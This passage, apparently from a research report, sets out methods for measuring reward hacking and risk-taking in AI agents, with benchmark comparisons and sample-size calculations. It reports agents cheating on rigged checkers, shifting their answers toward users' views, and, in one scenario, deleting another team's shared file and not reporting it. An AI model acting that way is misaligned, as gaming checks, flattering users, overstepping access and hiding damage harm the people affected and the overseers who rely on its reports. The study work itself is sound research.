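**Human review** is the usual check on the other methods, but its weakness is its small scale. Thaman read 50 runs that the program had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. With a sample of only 50, though, as many as 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain a hack, which would be several times the number of hacks the program found in most models.

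Reviewers should read runs selected at random from every part of the ranking, without knowing each run's rank or the message the agent received. If they read the top-ranked runs more suspiciously, they will report more reward hacking in those runs even when it is no more common there.

A study of rank should also record attempts to cheat separately from successes, because attempts show what the agent chose to do, while successes determine what selection and training will favour. CheatBench's rules vary on whether a failed attempt counts as cheating. In one of its maths settings, a failed attempt to open the planted proof counts, while in the other only a successful read does.

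### One model, two very different base rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports scores for three models that CheatBench also tested.

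| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats almost three times as often on one test as on the other, and Gemini and Grok swap places.

Much of the gap for Opus 5.5 comes from one category. CheatBench weights its ten categories equally, and the model cheated in 62% of runs in mathematical research but never in five other categories. Without mathematics, its average would be 5.6%. The average also combines categories that are scored differently. The sycophancy score measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, while a software task counts as cheating if any recorded attempt cheats. An agent that cheats in 10% of attempts would score 41% on the software tasks if it had five attempts at each.

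The tests also put agents in different situations. In several CheatBench tasks, honest work cannot succeed. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, and the reviewer of business documents never prefers the agent's work to the planted reference. The agents don't know this, but they get repeated rejections, and Vaid's experiments suggest that hearing only of failures can lead some agents to cheat. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, but its definition of cheating is broader in some ways and includes crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

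The software around the model can affect cheating as much as the task does. When Phan and colleagues replaced Muse Spark 1.3's own agent program with a general one, the model's cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. In BaitBench, a similar switch did not significantly change the results of either of two models. Adding "Don't cheat!" to CheatBench's prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

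A model has no single base rate of cheating, so a researcher can't measure the effect of rank by comparing a ranked experiment with a score published elsewhere. She needs to run the ranked and unranked conditions on the same tasks, in the same software, with the same labels. Even then, the effect may be larger or smaller where agents cheat in one run in a hundred than where they cheat in half of runs.

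### Three measures of risk-taking

The spread of true outcomes is the most direct measure of risk-taking. The researcher runs the same task many times in each condition and compares the standard deviations of the true reward, because the proxy reward would mix in the scorer's errors. But a wide spread doesn't prove that the agent chose a risk, since a clumsy agent also gets varied results. The researcher can check the logs to see whether a safer action was available.

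The rate of severe failures measures the damage, which a developer often cares about more. A severe failure needs to be defined in advance. A researcher could adopt the scale in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports from Reward Hacking in the Wild. The scale's levels are no real damage, recoverable loss, real cost to recover, and irreversible or critical harm. A model assigned 3.4% of the reports to the last level. This is not a failure rate, because the reports are complaints and nobody knows how many runs went well.

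Some failures belong in both counts. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. It met the target in a way that defeated the purpose and also did serious damage.

The third measure is a choice between options with known odds. The researcher might offer an agent two repair tools, one that always brings the code to 36 passing tests and one that brings it to 40 or 32 with equal probability. The averages are equal, so the choice shows only the agent's attitude to risk. Luck doesn't affect this measure, because the researcher observes the decision rather than its outcome.

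If the agent believes that a rival has 38 passes and only the winner counts, the second tool is the right choice, since 36 passes always lose. To find out whether low rank makes the agent reckless or the agent is playing the contest well, the experimenter needs a version in which the agent is told its rank but rewarded only for its own test results. The choice should also be part of a real task, because Ozer and Nti found almost no relation between what models chose in written dilemmas and what they did in code.

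### How many samples a study needs

Suppose that a researcher wants to detect a rise in the hack rate from p₁ in one condition to p₂ in another. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, she needs about

7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent samples in each condition. For a doubling from 1% to 2%, that is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

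| Doubling of the hack rate | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

These figures hold only if the labels are perfect and the runs are independent. With the judge described above, which catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, detecting the doubling from 1% takes about 6,500 samples per condition. Runs on the same task also tend to resemble each other. If each condition used its own tasks, with 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement would nearly triple. Spreading the runs over many tasks, with a few runs each, reduces this problem, and using the same tasks in both conditions removes much of it.

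Most existing studies are much smaller. In the experiment on turn-by-turn selection, the baseline without selection had only 430 passing attempts, four of which were hacks. CheatBench typically uses 20 runs per task, and a model that never cheats in 20 runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 14%. Such tests are large enough to distinguish Claude Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but not a 1% cheating rate from a 2% one.

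Studying the spread of outcomes takes relatively few samples. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, about 20 samples per condition are enough to detect a doubling of the standard deviation. But a disaster that happens in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples.

A researcher with a limited budget can start with tasks on which the model cheats fairly often, where 200 samples per condition will detect a doubling of the cheating rate. If reported rank has no visible effect, she can rule out a large effect on those tasks. She would still need the larger study before claiming anything about a model that rarely cheats.
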